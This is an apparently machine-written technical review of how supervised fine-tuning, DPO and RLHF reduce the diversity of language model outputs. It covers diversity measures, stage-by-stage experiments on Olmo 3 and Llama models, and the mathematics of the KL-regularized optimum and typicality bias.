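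Whether Model A's 1.2 effective answers amount to collapse depends on what distribution they are compared with. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, treat all valid answers as equally desirable, so a model gets the top score only if it chooses evenly among them. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso when asked for a random city in the world. An even spread is a sensible ideal for that request but a poor one for a simulated opinion poll, where the model should give each answer as often as the public does.

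Skobelev and colleagues take the distribution that the model is supposed to imitate as the reference. They ask why a model's C might differ from the target's after supervised fine-tuning. Write $p$ for the target's probabilities, $q$ for the model's, and $b$ for the model's bias, meaning the average of $q$ over many repeated training runs minus $p$. The average gap then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \text{variance of } q + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b$$

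The variance is how much the model's probabilities vary between training runs, and it can only make answers more alike. Suppose the target is a fair coin, and training on a small sample gives heads a probability of 0.6 in half the runs and 0.4 in the other half. The average probability is 0.5, which is correct, but the model's C is 0.52 in every run, compared with 0.50 for the coin.

The squared bias also can't be negative. The last term, which Skobelev and colleagues call target-bias alignment, is positive when the model's errors shift probability toward answers that are already common and negative when they shift it toward rare ones. Suppose 90% of people say "yes" and 10% say "no", while the model always gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The squared bias is 0.08 and the alignment term is −0.32, so the gap is −0.24. The model's C is 0.58 and the people's is 0.82, so R is about 0.7. If the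 model instead gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, both terms are positive and R is about 1.2.

To measure the three parts directly, Skobelev and colleagues invented two artificial languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small models on each. When trained from random weights, the models were too varied with the least training data and too concentrated with most larger amounts. They conclude that fine-tuning does not inherently make a model more or less varied. That is true of the total, but two of the three parts always push toward collapse, so a model with small random errors and no bias will be slightly too repetitive.

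They also prove a limit on how large the gap can be:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Here the KL divergence is averaged over the target's answers, and it equals the part of the cross-entropy penalty that a perfect imitator would avoid. The proof uses the fact that C is an average over pairs of answers. Similarity lies between 0 and 1, so this average can't change by more than the distance between the two distributions over pairs. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between them. Two independent draws have exactly twice the KL divergence of one, so the bound is the square root of the KL divergence for a single answer. In the example with 90% and 70%, the KL divergence is about 0.116 and its square root is 0.34, which is above the actual gap of 0.24.

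A model therefore can't imitate a target almost perfectly and still have the wrong amount of variety. But the bound is weak for long answers, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. Once the total reaches 1, the bound allows any gap in C, and a 500-token program reaches that total at an average of 0.002 per token. A small gap can also be large relative to the target's C. If the target has 100 effective answers, its C is 0.01, and a gap of 0.01 can double it.

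The survey experiment avoids these problems because each answer is a single choice from a list. Skobelev and colleagues used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. Each prompt contained a description of a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, a survey question, and an instruction to answer with the letter of one option. The researchers calculated C from the model's probabilities for the letters and compared it with how often two real respondents from the same group agreed. They tested four small models already tuned to follow instructions. For three of them, the median R before any further training was between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. For the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, it was between 0.99 and 1.10.

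Fine-tuning on real responses brought every model close to the human level. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median R stayed within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move R further from 1, and Qwen3.5-2B went from 0.99 to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. After training on all the data, the medians were still between 1.03 and 1.08 when the comparison used only respondents whose answers weren't used in training or validation. The models had already seen the questions, however, so the result doesn't show that the variety would carry over to other questions.

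An R of 1 also doesn't mean that a model's answers match people's. A model that says "no" 90% of the time when 90% of people say "yes" has an R of exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between options to match the people. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 at the start and between 0.06 and 0.11 after training on all the data.

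Their other experiment used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. Each model wrote 32 Python programs per problem. To compare two programs, the researchers converted each into a tree of its grammatical structure, ignoring variable names, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Two programs with 34-part trees that differed by two edits had a similarity of 1 − 2/68, or 0.97.

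| Median R on the same problems | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemma models | 1.04 and 1.64 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Two Qwen models | 0.74 and 0.84 | 0.92 and 1.00 |

The Qwen models started out more varied than the human programmers, the Gemma models started out less varied, and all four ended nearer to 1. This evidence is weaker than the survey results because only valid Python programs counted, and before fine-tuning these made up just 13.5% of one Qwen model's output. The models also ran with different default settings, including a reasoning mode for one.

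The models in these experiments were trained on examples from the target distribution. Preference tuning instead moves a model toward the distribution with the highest score after the KL penalty, so even unlimited preference data might not bring R to 1.

### The branching factor

All the across-sample measures compare finished answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead measure how many choices a model has at each step. Their branching factor takes the entropy of the whole answer, divides it by the number of tokens and converts the result into a number of equally likely options:

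$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N})}{N}\right)$$

Here $H(Y_{1:N})$ is the entropy of an answer of $N$ tokens, computed with natural logarithms. A branching factor of 2 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

Yang and colleagues compared base models with "aligned" models, which had later training such as SFT and preference tuning. They mostly used the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.9. The base models' branching factor was usually two to five times higher. The difference was largest in the opening tokens, where the factor could be as high as 12 for base models, compared with 1.2 for aligned ones. The factor usually fell as an answer went on, in both kinds of model. When the researchers replaced the model's own text with random tokens, the factor jumped and then fell again, so this decline is separate from the effect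 of tuning.

Small differences in branching factor compound over the length of an answer. A model with a branching factor of 1.2 has the equivalent of about 83 million equally likely 100-token answers, while a model with a branching factor of 1.02 has about seven. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a related result about sampling rules that discard low-ranked tokens. If valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, a rule that keeps answers valid has to discard some valid continuations at many steps, and these losses multiply. For example, if the rule keeps 95% of valid continuations at each of 50 steps, only 8% of the valid answers can still be generated.

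The branching factor's raw value depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so only comparisons between models with the same vocabulary are safe. Yang and colleagues give this warning themselves, though both their paper and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a chapter based on it, call the measure "token-invariant". The branching factor also ignores meaning, so an even choice between two synonyms gives that step a branching factor of 2. Next-token entropy has the same problem, as the wedding stories illustrated. Yang and colleagues contrast a model that makes such a choice with one that picks a single token 99% of the time and otherwise produces something wildly different. They count the second model as highly varied across samples despite a branching factor near 1. That seems generous, since two of its samples would differ only about 2% of the time.

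A low branching factor means that the next token is easy to predict from the text so far, whether or not the model is looping. A model reciting a memorized poem has almost no choice at any step, yet it moves from line to line and stops at the end. A model repeating one sentence also has almost no choice, because each repetition makes the next predictable. With the lengths assumed earlier, the branching factor is about 1.002 for Model A, which never loops, and about 1.005 for Model B, which always does.

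## At which stage of training do answers become alike?

Yang and colleagues found a branching factor two to five times higher in base models than in aligned ones, but the aligned models had gone through several kinds of training. To find out which step removed the variety, researchers need to compare the versions of a model between steps. In the most detailed comparison of this kind, most of the loss had happened by the end of SFT, before any preference tuning. How much each later step removed depended on the task and on how varied the model's answers still were when the step began.

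### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF narrows a model's answers more than SFT does. They trained LLaMA 7B, an open base model, to summarize Reddit posts. The SFT version imitated about 120,000 existing summaries. The RLHF version started from the SFT version and trained against a reward model that had learned from about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. A third method, best-of-16, left the SFT model unchanged. The model wrote 16 summaries of each post, and the researchers kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

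They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT, in both n-grams and embeddings. An entailment-based score showed no meaningful difference.

To compare answers to different prompts, the researchers took one summary of each post. RLHF reduced variety here too, but only slightly. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as RLHF, but its summaries were about as varied as those from SFT, or more varied, on the n-gram and embedding scores. Choosing high-scoring summaries therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model's output uniform across posts, and the training itself must contribute. Kirk and colleagues took RLHF's drop in variety as evidence for the third sense of mode collapse, in which a model writes in one style whatever the request.

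When they tried the same measurements on models that follow general instructions, they found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They suspected the measures were at fault, because they suit short texts and these answers were long, especially the RLHF model's. Another possible reason is that the SFT model had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. A model that imitates an RLHF model may already have about as little variety in its answers as one trained with RLHF directly.

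When Kirk and colleagues increased the weight of the KL penalty, the summaries became worse and less varied, although the 2023 reply to janus had suggested that the penalty preserves variety.

The experiment supports the view that RLHF makes summaries more alike than SFT does. But the comparison of variety didn't include the base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

### Conflicting answers

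O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, followed a series of models through each step of a controlled training process. They measured the variety of next-token predictions separately from the variety of finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. This fits the objection to the 2023 reply, which was that a model can have many choices for each word and still always reach the same ending.

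Researchers have disagreed about which training step reduces the variety of answers most. Karouzos and colleagues cite O'Mahony and colleagues as attributing collapse in creative tasks to the reward step. Karouzos and colleagues also cite papers from 2025 that found the steepest drop in variety at DPO in storytelling and at SFT in reasoning.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 paper by Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu on whether models reflect the conceptual associations of human populations. According to the 2024 paper's title, alignment reduces models' conceptual diversity. But "alignment" can cover several steps of training, so this result doesn't show which step is responsible.

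The findings about separate steps can all be true if the step that reduces variety most differs between models. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the step depends on the training data.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

To test this, they compared 13 versions of Olmo 3. One was the base model. Three were versions of Think, which reasons at length, one each after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Another three were the corresponding versions of Instruct, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

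The models answered prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Each model generated 16 answers per prompt, and most tasks had about 500 prompts. The main measure was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

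| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came during SFT, which removed 45% to 80% of what the base model had, depending on the task. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the SFT examples, which came from only two other models. Two related models are likely to answer in similar ways, and SFT trains the model to reproduce that narrow range. DPO then had little variety left to remove. If a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, the better and worse answers in a pair will both be close to that answer, and training on the difference changes little.

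Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The −38% in the table compares Instruct with the base model, but Instruct started from the version of Think that had already lost 62%, so its SFT raised the level by 24 percentage points. On the median task, it recovered 40% of what Think's SFT had removed. SFT therefore made answers more alike in Think and more varied in Instruct, which is good evidence that the method alone doesn't determine the outcome. But the experiment can't show what Instruct's examples would have done to the base model directly.

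Karouzos and colleagues describe Think as collapsing at SFT and Instruct as collapsing at DPO. The description of Instruct fits only some tasks. On nine of the 15, Instruct lost more diversity during SFT than during DPO.

| Instruct's change on | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −49% | −9% | −4% |
| Contested values | −65% | −11% | −1% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20% | −53% | −1% |
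| Questions about common misconceptions | −8% | −48% | −12% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39% | +21% | −37% |

DPO made answers to the school mathematics problems more varied, but reinforcement learning then removed more variety than DPO had added. So even within one model, no single stage was responsible for the loss of variety on every task.

One direct way to test the effect of the training data is to train copies of one model on either varied or uniform examples and keep everything else the same. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) does this with worked solutions to reasoning problems, then applies the same reinforcement learning to each copy. It reports that the varied examples led to better generalization, but solving new kinds of problems is a different outcome from giving varied answers to one problem.

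On many tasks, RL-Zero training barely changed the base model, so the model would naturally keep most of its variety. The 93% for RL-Zero is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless when applied to a base model. The base model's first answer was right on 56% of the school mathematics problems, and the RL-Zero versions scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think.

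The clearest exception is a version that trained for longer on programming. The training clearly worked, as this version solved about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, while the base model solved less than a fifth. Its answers were as varied overall as the base model's, with an average distance of 0.44 compared with 0.41, but its correct answers were more alike, at 0.07 compared with 0.12.

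The type of reward also seems to matter. The RL-Zero version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while the original version rewarded for working code kept 88%.

### Other models

All 13 versions belong to one family and have 7 billion parameters. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The base model's average distance was 0.32 at that temperature and 0.37 at the settings Olmo's developers recommend for it, so using one temperature probably made the losses of diversity look slightly smaller than they would with each model at its usual settings.

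The more serious limitation is that Olmo 3 wasn't trained with classical RLHF. Its preference pairs didn't come from people rating the model's answers, and its reinforcement learning used checkable rewards instead of a reward model of human preferences. The results therefore can't show how much variety classical RLHF would remove. The summaries that Kirk and colleagues studied are better evidence of that.

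Shypula and colleagues compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used 100 story prompts and 108 open-ended programming tasks. They reported differences as effect sizes (the difference between two groups divided by the spread of results within them) and counted anything above 0.8 as large.

| Reduction in variety, as an effect size | From base to SFT | From SFT to preference-tuned |
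|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Programs | 0.4 | 1.9 |

For stories, SFT and the later training each made answers much more alike. For programs, the effect of SFT was too small to distinguish from chance, and the clear reduction in variety came afterwards. The "preference-tuned" group here includes every model trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The story scores came from a judge model that rated how much two stories overlapped, and the program scores came from embeddings, so the two rows aren't directly comparable. The pattern for programs is the opposite of that in Olmo 3's Think version, which lost about 70% of its variety on such tasks during SFT. The stage that most reduces variety evidently differs between model families as well as between tasks.

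### More varied wording, fewer meanings

Averaged over the 15 tasks, Olmo 3's embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, or effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. But the n-gram score often rose. On questions about contested values, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in Think. On some tasks it fell, such as school mathematics, from 0.45 to 0.32.

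Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models express the same content in different words. SFT could produce this pattern. Suppose a hundred example answers to similar requests make the same three points in different words. The model minimizes its training loss by always making those three points and spreading its probability over the wordings. Its answers will share few n-grams, but their embeddings will be close together.

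Some of the rise may instead come from the measure, because repetition within an answer also lowers the n-gram score. Untuned models sometimes loop, as davinci did in the greentexts, so a tuned model could score higher simply by looping less.

Stories show the largest gap between variety and quality. The base model's 16 stories had a Vendi score of 6.9, the highest of any task, and both Think and Instruct ended at 2.6. Most of the narrowing came early, with Think's SFT alone reducing the embedding distance from 0.54 to 0.24. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the final models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. The RL-Zero versions kept all the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

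The base model is a weak baseline because it was not trained to answer requests, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that model judges have known limitations with creative writing. The result still shows why ordinary quality tests miss the problem. When a judge compares only two stories at a time, the tuned model can win every comparison with much the same story.

### Without the chain of thought

Think was trained differently from Instruct, and it also writes out a chain of thought before answering. To test whether writing the chain of thought made the answers alike, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty one at the start of each answer, so the model had to answer immediately. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task, and conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

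Their figures support the first claim on 12 of the 15 tasks. For the final Think model, the embedding distance rose or fell by less than 0.06, and the largest increase was for stories, from 0.20 to 0.25. Without the chain of thought, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on school mathematics and by 28 on algebra, with almost no change in variety. This makes sense if the chain mainly helps the model reach an answer it already favors. Removing it would then make the model less reliable without changing which answers training has made likely.

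The three summarization tasks are different. Without the chain of thought, the distance between summaries roughly doubled.

| Summaries of | Distance with the chain | Distance without it | Base model | Wins against a reference summary, with the chain | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 98% | 50% |
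| BBC articles | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 96% | 74% |

For Reddit posts, removing the chain of thought brought variety nearly back to the base model's level, but the summaries became much worse and lost even more often than the base model's. Removing the chain can therefore restore variety, but there is little sign that this variety is useful, since it may consist largely of different bad summaries. The model also learned to reason before answering, so running it without the chain is unusual and makes the results harder to interpret. The comparison covers only final answers, so it doesn't show how varied the chains of thought were.

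Besides the chain of thought, an assistant's format includes a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) as finding that chat templates cause diversity to collapse. One plausible reason is that a tuned model sees these markers around its training examples, so it learns to answer like those examples when the markers are present.

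janus's random-number test, in which text-davinci-002 became much less biased once the prompt imitated a Python session, had pointed in the same direction. If templates have a similar effect, a tuned model may still be able to produce varied answers that its usual format suppresses. Switching off the chain of thought can't rule this out, because it leaves the rest of the format in place. It also complicates comparisons with base models. If only the tuned model runs with a template, the measured difference combines the effect of training with the effect of the format.

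### How much of the loss is only the removal of wrong answers?

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. This narrowing is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss of variety it explains by using their two embedding distances, one over all answers and one over correct answers only.

In school mathematics, for example, the distance over all answers fell by 0.094 between the base model and the final Instruct model. Over correct answers only, it fell by 0.061. Roughly 65% of the loss is therefore real narrowing among correct answers, and the rest comes from removing errors. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each task, based on the paper's averages.

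| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
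| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues themselves report similar shares for most tasks: 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for format instructions and less than 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP, they describe 38% of the loss as real narrowing, but their averages give about 62%. Since the two figures sum to 100%, they may have reported the share that comes from removing errors instead.

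The HumanEval figure is the least certain. The calculation requires at least two correct answers to a problem, and the base model rarely solved these problems. Its score therefore comes from the few it could solve, which were probably easier and left less room for different solutions. If so, its correct answers look less varied than they would on the full set, and the 10% figure is too low.

Variety among correct answers is useful to programs that take a majority vote, an exception Christiano noted. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy in school mathematics from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little to gain. Algebra allows a fairer comparison, because one RL-Zero version and Think without its chain of thought were each right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero version's correct answers were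 about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for Think without its chain of thought.

Shypula and colleagues accounted for quality differently, by counting how many different good answers a model produces in a fixed number of attempts. Each programming task described the form of the input, such as a list of sets of four numbers, and the model could write any function that processed it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if all their results matched. They drew 32 programs per task and defined effective diversity as the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

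Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than SFT models overall, but more duplicates among their valid programs. Suppose each model generates 32 programs. If the SFT model writes 12 valid programs, ten of them different, its effective diversity is 10/32, or 31%. If the preference-tuned model writes 28 valid programs, 16 of them different, its effective diversity is 16/32, or 50%, even though a larger share of its valid programs are duplicates.

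The size of the advantage depends on the scoring method. The paper also defines a version of the score that compares pairs of programs and counts a valid program and a broken one as different. Sixteen copies of one valid program and 16 broken programs would score about 0.52 under that version, even though they include only one distinct valid program. The standard for validity is also easy to meet, since a pointless function passes if it runs.

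For stories, the judge model rates the quality of each of two texts and how different they are, and the score is the product of these three numbers. Suppose tuning raises quality from 0.5 to 0.9 and halves the difference between stories from 0.8 to 0.4. The score rises from 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.20, to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.32. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models, even though their stories were more alike. The higher score may matter to someone who wants several good drafts from one model, but it matters less to an editor who receives one story from each of a hundred people using the same model.

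## Why does preference tuning favour a few answers?

Shypula and colleagues compared Llama models and found that preference tuning made both stories and programs much more alike than they were after SFT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) suggests that the switch from predicting text to maximizing a reward is partly responsible. Later work made this idea precise by calculating what a perfectly tuned model would do. Other explanations concern the people who supply the preferences and the steps of training.

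### The best distribution under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF's objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty, is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the tuned model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, and $r(y)$ is its reward. To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution:

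$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

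Ideal tuning multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If all three have the same reward, they get the same multiplier, so their probabilities are unchanged after rescaling.

Now suppose the third answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the others' and β is 0.05. Its multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4, times theirs. That raises its weight from 0.2 to 1.48, and the three weights total 2.28. Dividing each weight by 2.28 gives probabilities of about 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65.

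The optimum is a compromise between reward and penalty. If the rewards are 0, 0 and 0.1, staying at the reference gives an objective of 0.020. Always giving the third answer raises the reward to 0.1, but the penalty is about 0.08, so the objective is slightly less than 0.020. At the optimum, the objective is about 0.041.

The inventors of DPO derived it from this same formula, so in the ideal case it aims for the same distribution.

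### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the formula to argue that a lack of variety is often what the objective asks for. Their paper later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. It starts from the ratio between two answers' probabilities, from which $Z$ cancels out:

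$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A fixed difference in reward multiplies the odds by a factor that grows exponentially as β falls. The table shows the effect on the three answers when the third answer's reward is 0.1 higher.

| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Effective number of answers |
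|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 1.0 |

At first, tuning makes the answers slightly more varied, because the rarest answer has the highest reward. At a β of 0.01, the other two answers have almost no probability left. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

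A reward model will rarely give two equally good jokes exactly the same score. If their scores differ by 0.1 for no good reason, the objective still favours the higher-scoring joke, and a low β makes the tuned model choose it over the other almost every time.

The formula also predicts the value of β at which an unusual answer becomes more likely than a common one. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a distribution over 100 options, including two groups of good options. Those in the common group had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7% each, while those in the rarer group had a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.3% each. The formula predicts the switch at a β of about 0.13. After training, the common group was more likely at a β of 0.15 and the rarer group at 0.10.

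Real language models are harder to predict, because training may stop long before the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 10,000 user requests, using scores from a reward model. Two standard reinforcement learning methods lowered the average embedding distance between answers from 0.22 to 0.19. The n-gram score rose, as it had in Olmo 3, and the number of distinct answers among ten stayed at about four. This loss of diversity is mild compared with the last row of the table.

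An earlier result fits the formula poorly. When Kirk and colleagues increased β, the weight of the KL penalty, their models' summaries became less varied. Under the formula, a very large β should instead return variety to the SFT model's higher level. The tuned models may not have been close to the optimum, in which case the formula doesn't predict how varied their summaries should have been.

### Equal rewards

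GX-Chen and colleagues blame two common settings, low β and giving every correct answer the same reward, as reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually does. When two correct answers get the same reward, the second term of the ratio formula is zero, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model produces one correct solution 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, the first will still be 15 times as likely as the second after ideal tuning.

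GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. Compared with the reference model, though, the tuned model has lost only the wrong answers. When answers earn equal rewards, tuning preserves any existing imbalance between them. As Casper and colleagues point out, a model trained on web text is a convenient starting point for tuning, not a principled one, so there is no particular reason to preserve its imbalances.

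GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards by training another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to give a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the model used the right format, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and different random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model had already favoured.

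This is more collapse than the formula predicts. If the starting model wrote 1 four times as often as 2, the ideal tuned model should do the same. Some runs even ended on the less common number, though every run had the same target odds between 1 and 2. Training on equal rewards can therefore destroy variety, but the optimum alone doesn't explain how.

### Reversing the KL divergence

A popular explanation for collapse is the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is called reverse KL and averages over the tuned model's answers. Dropping an answer adds little to the penalty, since a dropped answer no longer enters the average. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's answers, so dropping one of them completely makes the penalty infinite. This suggests that switching to forward KL would preserve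 variety.

A language model is flexible enough to represent a target distribution with two separate peaks, so forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the model matches the target exactly. Whether the trained model should have two peaks therefore depends on whether the target does. The intuition that reverse KL favours one peak comes from fitting a curve too simple to match the target. If the only available fit is a single bell curve, minimizing reverse KL puts it on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both.

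With a forward penalty, the target changes to

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example with a β of 0.05, the result is again about 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65. At 0.01, forward KL gives 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92. That is gentler than the reverse penalty, which left the first two answers with about one chance in 10,000 each, but it is still far narrower than the reference. When two answers have equal rewards, forward KL also leaves their odds unchanged, so it can't correct an imbalance in the reference model.

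An entropy bonus, which directly rewards a spread-out distribution, changes the target more helpfully. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus with weight η raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η) and divides the rewards by β + η instead of β. In the example, a bonus with weight 0.05 gives probabilities of about 0.29, 0.22 and 0.49. However, if β and η are both small, a slight difference in reward still puts most of the probability on the higher-reward answers. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, MARA, which adjusts the rewards so that all good answers end up equally likely.

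### Possible answers and likely answers

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the same formula to argue that the KL penalty prevents collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they trained one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them, and they wanted the first model to keep producing different kinds of mistakes. They prove in an appendix that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, the optimum does too, because $\exp(r/\beta)$ is always positive. They conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

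The proof is correct, but it shows only that every answer remains possible. With a β of 0.01, the first answer in the example still has a probability of about 0.0001, but two samples would match more than 99.9% of the time, so the effective number of answers is almost one. If each answer were a single token, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would remove the two less likely answers.

Non-zero probability is also too weak a standard to identify collapse in language models, because they normally compute their probabilities with a function that never outputs exactly zero. Even text-davinci-002, which strongly preferred 97, left every other number possible. Juneja and colleagues emphasize that the probabilities never reach zero, but they also note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers as the penalty's weight approaches zero. This agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues,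 who emphasize that the probabilities of other answers can become too small to matter.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Under the formula, equally good answers should keep their odds if the reward reflects only how good they are. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reward usually also reflects typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to predict. They base this on psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have encountered before, and on evidence that people judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process.

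They measure familiarity by the probability a base model gives to a text, and write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \text{noise}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum, and leaving out the noise, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

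The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1. With an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.05, the exponent is 5. If raters find the three answers equally useful, their weights are 0.5⁵, 0.3⁵ and 0.2⁵, which rescale to about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. This is equivalent to applying a temperature of 0.2 to whole answers, and it reduces the effective number of answers from 2.6 to 1.2.

Typicality bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most for requests with many good answers, such as jokes and stories. It could operate even with a perfect reward model, because a model that accurately predicts people's preferences will also learn their biases.

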